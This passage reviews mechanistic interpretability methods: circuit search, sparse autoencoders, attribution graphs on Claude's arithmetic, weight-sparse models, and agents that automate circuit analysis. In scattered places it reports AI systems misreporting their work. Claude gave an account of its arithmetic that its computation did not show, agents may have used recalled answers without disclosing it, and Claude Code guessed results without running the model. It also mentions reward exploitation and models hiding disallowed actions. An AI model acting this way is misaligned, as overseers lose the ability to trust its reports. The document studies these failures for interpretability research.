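Even a search with a guarantee depends on a person to choose the task and write the prompts. Rai and colleagues group examples before the search, which relaxes the assumption that one mechanism handles them all, but a researcher still supplies the examples. The corrupted inputs, the metric and the threshold each changed ACDC's results substantially, and the choice of units can change them too. In the docstring model, one head does two jobs at two token positions, and ACDC couldn't reveal this because it treated the head as a single unit.

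People also have to interpret the algorithm's output. In an early project, Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They split the graph by token position and found that the busiest component was an MLP block at the word "is", which has nothing to do with gender. A person might not have thought to look there. But ACDC produced only a diagram of connections. The researchers had to work out that the model gathers information about the name at "is" before using it, and then check that the heads attended to the expected words when the model ran without any patching.

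## Learned features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks, the parts a model's designers built, are awkward units for an explanation because each does several jobs. One head in the docstring model did two jobs at two token positions, and Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components were barely specific to their tasks. Another approach is to train a second network to find smaller units in the model's activations. Researchers call these units *features* and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

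### Learning the units from data

Neurons are smaller units than attention heads, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Suppose a model has two dimensions for three concepts and gives them directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strength for all three concepts. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two are measured at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

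A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It converts an activation x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for active features. A *transcoder* has the same form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, which lets researchers calculate how features in one layer affect features in the next.

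The training objective only rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features match human concepts and whether the transcoder computes the output in the same way as the model.

### From one prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known way of building circuits from features. They worked at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The result is an *attribution graph*, which describes how the model chose one token on one prompt:

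1. Train a *replacement model*, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLP blocks. The team used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record which features are active and where each head attends.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at their recorded values.
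4. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP block's output, add the missing part as an *error node*. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
5. Calculate the effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
6. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.
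7. Label the remaining features and merge similar ones into groups, called supernodes.
8. Test the graph by changing features in the original model.

Freezing makes step 5 simple. A feature normally affects both what a head moves and where the head attends, and these effects multiply. With attention fixed, each effect is a product of two numbers:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

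Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" contributes 3.0 to a later feature, a feature for "ends in 9" contributes 2.5, and an error node contributes −0.5. The total is 5.0. If the later feature's threshold is 4, it becomes active, but removing just one of the two digit features would leave it inactive.

Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, so this method avoids averaging over prompts that the model may handle differently. But one graph can't show how widely a mechanism applies.

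### How Claude adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has several parallel routes. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Another estimates the sum's rough size by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Together, these two routes give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

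Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs an intermediate lookup step. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. If a "sum is 5" feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the same four contributions would also make it active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers.

Reversing the activations of the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the last digit doesn't always change as neatly as the graph suggests.

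In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before and did not show the method Claude described. The researchers argue that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

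Some of the evidence fits both parallel routes and carrying. The graph includes a step for adding 6 and 9, as carrying would, and carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59. The estimate near 92 survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, which is stronger evidence against carrying because carrying makes the tens digit depend on the ones digit. A carrying step could still be hidden in the error nodes, so the experiment is better evidence that the parallel routes exist than that carrying is absent.

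The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the year of the cited volume should be 1995. Replacing the feature with the lookup feature for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is part of a general mechanism.

### How much a graph leaves out

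Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure is a rough guide to how often the method helps and shouldn't be read as an error rate.

Without error nodes, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. The features' average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

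The share of computation in error nodes varies from graph to graph. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and 39 percent started at error nodes. By a more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained paths, the explained share was 80 percent. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what caused the model to refuse. This is a serious gap because strange prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

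Freezing attention also hides how the model chooses where to attend. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally". The graph shows that the model repeated "Sally" from earlier in the text, but omits the matching step that explains why it chose that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B and not to anything about 1945. An attribution graph of the IOI task would probably miss the S-Inhibition heads' main effect, which is to change where the Name Movers attend.

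A July 2025 follow-up listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as progress but notes that the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

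Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

### Same output, different mechanism

A replacement model can match the original model's output without working in the same way. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a set of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other.

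*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a more general form of the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. A graph with short, parallel paths may therefore reflect the transcoder's design more than the model's mechanism. This warrants some caution about the parallel routes found for arithmetic addition, though interventions independently support them.

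Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew with each layer, so claims about neighbouring steps are more secure than claims about a long chain.

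### Labels, groups and prompts

People still have to interpret the graph. The team labelled features mainly by reading texts that activated them, and found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. For addition, they could check the labels by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on texts alone. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Labels for concepts such as "harmful request" are probably less accurate, since nobody can list every case.

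The researchers also merged features by hand, after finding that no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. On an acronym prompt, they merged three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered there. The simplified diagrams leave out features that the team considered necessary but boring, such as those for "this is a maths problem". Most readers see these simplified diagrams, but the team did not measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

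Some choices make the intervention tests easier to pass. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure holds other activations fixed, so some effects agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also chose labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

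Others can now repeat this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for models with public weights. It computes the graphs, displays them for labelling, and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive display, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

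### Different features from the same model

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice can give different features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data but with different random seeds, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Two SAEs can reconstruct the activations about equally well with different features, so finding a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model itself uses it.

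The size of the dictionary matters too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. A researcher could easily mistake this splitting of features for evidence that the model uses different mechanisms in different contexts.

If a researcher trains a new transcoder at each checkpoint, the attribution graphs may differ only because the transcoders differ, and the researcher could mistake this for a transition in the model during training. Training two transcoders with different seeds at one checkpoint would show how much difference to expect when the model hasn't changed. Another option is a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on the two checkpoints being compared, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 partly to get consistent features across models.

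Neurons avoid this source of variation because they are part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and built circuits directly from them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons had one main role, judged by the circuits they took part in.

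AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time, but the model only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easy. Predicting the strong activations token by token was harder, and the predicted values reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron.

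In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Even if he is right, readable neurons don't guarantee stable circuits, since Li and Subramani found that few of the neurons used on one example recur across the task.

### Training models with few connections

Another problem with sparse features is that each can have connections to millions of others, even though only a few hundred features may be active at once. Many of these connections are *interference weights*, which link features that are never active together and so never affect the model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by training small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000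 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two completions. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, *dense* model with the same overall loss. The circuits were very fine-grained, since each edge was a single weight.

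One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and needs 12 nodes and 9 edges:

- One neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
- Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

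The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly treat it as flat.

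The full model made this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. These tests are more convincing than a faithfulness score because they check predictions of new errors in an unaltered model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use a similar method.

The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test and that some form of causal scrubbing is needed. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the team's main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. Conmy and colleagues had already shown this risk with learned masks in a test on a shuffled network.

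Individual weights in weight-sparse models may be easier to trust than the pruned circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test with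 colons had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore carry some concepts across, but this doesn't show that the dense model connects those concepts the same way the sparse model does.

### Priorities in 2026

Two of the largest interpretability groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure progress on. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

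Lindsey says that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey also cites real incidents of models misbehaving, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to hide disallowed actions, and says investigators need to know what influenced those decisions.

Anthropic still works on learned features, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE. But its October update was about the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers without tracing how they connect. Goodfire has gone in the opposite direction, and Cammarata is more optimistic than before about understanding whole networks. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues proposed either building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 or bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow subject, such as deception.

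Lindsey's reasons are about urgency and aren't evidence that the earlier graphs were wrong. An investigator asking whether a model recognised that an action was forbidden may need only to read one concept reliably. But a claim that the model has changed its mechanism still requires evidence about the connections.

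## AI agents that carry out circuit analysis

A search algorithm such as ACDC returns a list of edges, but people still have to work out what each component does. Researchers are now giving this job to *agents*, language models that form a hypothesis about a component, design and run experiments to test it, and revise it if the results don't fit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system and examined how to tell whether its explanations were right.

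### From a circuit to a description

Their system starts with a circuit that somebody has already found:

1. A researcher supplies a task, 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components.
2. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studies one component at a time. It starts with the component's attention patterns and *logit lens* readings on ten prompts. The logit lens treats a component's output as if it were the model's final output, to see which tokens it favours.
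3. The agent writes down several hypotheses and requests experiments to tell them apart. It can ask for activation patching or more readings, and it can write new prompts.
4. It reads the results and repeats the process until it settles on a description.
5. Claude then sorts the components into groups with the same role, using only the descriptions and the evidence behind them.

In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, one of the three Name Movers in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. In the first readings, the head attended mostly to the person who receives the gift. The agent suggested several explanations, including that the head finds recipients, that it finds whoever isn't acting, or that it favours the first name. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action.

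These were sensible experiments, but the conclusion that the head carries structural information and not the identity of a name contradicts the logit lens result, which showed the head's output strongly favouring one particular name.

### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues ran the system on six circuits that researchers had already explained by hand. GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published role. The matches were often correct, but rarely all of them were. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. A version in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in a single pass did about as well.

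The judge only had to choose from a short list, so a description can match the right role and still contain mistakes, as the description of head 9.9 does. The published account of the greater-than circuit has only two roles, one for all its attention heads and one for all its MLP blocks, so knowing whether each component is a head or an MLP block would be enough to match them all correctly.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a Previous Token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. Researchers had also described 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the right object when the model tracks which object is in which box. Only 12 of them attended most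 strongly to that object on more than half of 500 prompts. The label may still describe what the 40 heads do together, but it is a poor standard for judging descriptions of single heads.

The agent may also have known some answers in advance. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed most of the heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, so a reader would have had no sign that it might be relying on memory. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, but it guessed a similar algorithm.

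To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed scrambled values into the results on IOI:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, and then it fell sharply. The fall shows that memory alone doesn't explain the scores. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because an agent could still have been reading the attention pattern or could have been using memory to fill in what the noise hid, and the test can't separate the two. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", and scrambling moves a fraction α of that weight to a random word. At α = 0.6, "Mary" gets about 0.32 and the random word about 0.48. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt, an agent could still spot "Mary" as the consistent choice.

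### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test the agent's groups of attention heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They first swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately swap the weights that determine what the heads write. The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's output probabilities from the two swaps.

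A *silhouette score* then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The averages were:

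| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but the published groups fit better on most tasks. An agent can't do well on the test just by sounding like the literature. However, the test doesn't evaluate the descriptions, so a system could form the right groups and mislabel all of them. Two heads that have little effect could also look interchangeable, while two heads that do the same job in different layers might not, because they receive different inputs. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

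### Circuits with known roles

Another way to keep agents from relying on recall is to test them on circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose circuits were designed in advance. They labelled the role of all 163 components, and left out the two IOI models because an agent might remember the answer. Their agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts.

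| Model behind the agent | Right category of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column overstate how well the agents perform. The counts suggest that two of the five categories apply only to attention heads and the other three only to MLP blocks. If so, an agent could get 64 percent right by always picking the most common category for each component type. The descriptions are a stricter test, and even the best agents score below 0.6 on them.

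The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, though almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it identified the task as often as HYVE did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Scoring only the final answer does not distinguish between these methods.

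The team also tried HYVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components is a small sample, but Gemini's fall from best to worst is a reason not to assume that success on designed circuits carries over to trained models.

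*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that evaluates the research process as well as the conclusion. It reads the code and data, reruns the experiments, and checks whether the findings extend to new inputs or models. On 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and agents, it caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found and reported 51 more. In one case, a research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original had used only some of the examples. When the evaluating agent was not allowed to run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80 percent to about 45 percent. The reviewers were three of the study's own researchers, and each piece of work had only one reviewer, so some of the 51 extra failures may be debatable.

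### Learning to search

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a different kind of agent to find circuits. The agent is a small neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. It automates only the search and doesn't explain what the circuit's components do.

EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 Small's edges down to the 3,000 with the highest scores. At each step the agent removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes every edge leaving one component, or stops. Its reward is the change in

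Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is a target. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness is below the target. Suppose w is 1, λ is 10 and τ is 0.9. Removing 30 edges earns 0.01 if faithfulness falls from 0.95 to 0.94, but costs 0.19 if it falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

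Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours, four versions each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, and tested it on seven others. These are the smallest circuits that each method found at a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (model runs) | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges (model runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
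| Gendered pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 (7,682) | None within 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

MechRL's circuits are much larger than ACDC's, and the table's run counts for MechRL leave out training, which took about 600,000 runs. For the last two behaviours, which were new to the agent, they also leave out about 40,000 runs of extra training on each. Counting this extra training, MechRL uses more runs than ACDC. Without the extra training, the agent would have to analyse about 100 new behaviours before it saved as many runs as the original training took, and its circuits would be even larger. Khadka claims only that a search procedure learned on some behaviours works on others, not that it saves runs overall. The evidence for this claim is good, because agents trained from scratch on a new behaviour for more than twice as long still kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as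 many edges.

An agent that earns reward for faithfulness might find circuits that score well without being the mechanism. Khadka ran three checks for this:

- *Recovery*: the circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.
- *Necessity*: removing the circuit from the model brought faithfulness close to zero.
- *Specificity*: random circuits of the same size also scored close to zero.

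Recovery is the only check that doesn't use the same faithfulness score as the reward, but it is easy to pass. The graph has only 158 nodes, so a circuit with several hundred edges is likely to touch many of the named heads by chance. Counting the named heads in random circuits would show how much of the recovery chance could explain. Scoring the circuits under an ablation the agent never trained on would be a better test of whether it exploited the reward.

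There is better evidence that the agent does more than copy EAP-IG. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made from the same number of EAP-IG's top-scoring edges. Between 30 and 50 percent of the agent's edges were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them usually reduced faithfulness. But Khadka kept the most faithful of several attempts by the agent, which gives the agent some advantage in this comparison.

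### Newer agents

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten agents on searching 131,072 learned features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a given concept. The best agent's features scored 92.9 at telling relevant texts from irrelevant ones, close to the 98.9 of features chosen by experts. The best score at making the model write about the concept was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents were therefore much better at finding features that correlate with a concept than features that control it.

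The agents' reasoning was uneven. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for "cat" after finding that it was also active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". But for "Portuguese" it chose a feature that its own test had shown to be more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attempts to automate the whole research process, using agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. On its own, the system reported "belief heads" in Pythia-1B. Each prompt described a person with a false belief, followed by a question about either what is true or what the person believes. Setting head 4.1 to zero reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Setting three other heads to zero reduced accuracy on the truth questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised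 accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00.

These heads clearly matter, but they may do something simpler than their name suggests. In these prompts, the text states the person's belief, while the model has to recall the true answer from memory. A head that copies from the text and heads that favour remembered facts would give the same results without representing beliefs. Testing the heads on prompts that contradict a known fact without mentioning anyone's belief would help show which explanation is right.

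It is also unclear how much agents gain from looking inside a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents looked for hidden behaviours in models, and the best tools that used only inputs and outputs worked better than those that read activations. Barez and colleagues cite a similar finding and treat the problem as open.

### Do agents remove human bias?

Agents can correct human mistakes. Haklay and colleagues rechecked head 2.6 because the agent's results disagreed with the published label. Agents can also try many more prompts than a person would have patience for. But they don't reliably avoid the errors people make. In Tan and colleagues' study, one agent was looking for a feature that represents symptoms. Its candidate was strongly active on a medical history with no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible.

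Agents also inherit assumptions from the people who write their instructions. The instructions in Haklay and colleagues' system give two reasons why patching a component might change nothing: it has no influence on the answer, or it carries the same information on both prompts. They omit a third reason, compensation by backup heads, which misled researchers in the IOI study. They also require a single hypothesis that covers most of the prompts. If a head does one job for one name order and a different job for the other, an agent may give a vague description that fits both and miss that the head's job changes.

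Agents can also pick up assumptions from the literature. Mechanist draws its hypotheses from a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. This made its hypotheses more varied, but they will probably inherit any assumption that most of those studies share, such as that each attention head has one role. Several explanations can fit the same network, so an agent whose sources describe only one may find support for it and stop looking. Agents may therefore reduce the influence of individual researchers' quirks but make the field's common assumptions harder to notice.

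### Oversight

Barez and colleagues warn that one model explaining thousands of components can repeat the same mistake in all of them, and that a polished report encourages people to trust it. If developers use the explanations to improve the model that writes them, its errors could also reinforce themselves. They recommend five safeguards:

1. Human experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5 percent, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged or approved.
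2. The system explains the same component several times with different settings or models, and tests some explanations by intervention. Disagreement triggers a review.
3. Auditors build components with deliberately misleading activations and check whether the system is fooled.
4. The system reports its confidence and an estimated error rate, based partly on mechanisms whose explanation is already known.
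5. Regulators treat untested explanations as hypotheses, and require a new analysis when the model or the system changes.

People would set the goals and standards, investigate failures and draw the conclusions, while the system did the bulk of the searching and drafting.

The sampling rule would reveal common errors but could miss rare ones. If 20 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, a 5 percent sample has about a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. Repeated explanations can also agree because the model has memorized a published answer. Barez and colleagues suggest using earlier human analyses as the known mechanisms in the fourth safeguard, but Haklay and colleagues' results show why that is risky. Designed circuits like those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark are safer. Khan and colleagues add that failed and incomplete experiments should stay visible to human reviewers, which would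 have exposed the cases where Claude Code never loaded the model.

Haklay and colleagues found that results varied considerably between runs. Researchers who use agents to compare checkpoints therefore need a baseline for chance variation, as they do with repeated circuit searches. The agent should analyse each checkpoint several times, without knowing which one it is studying.
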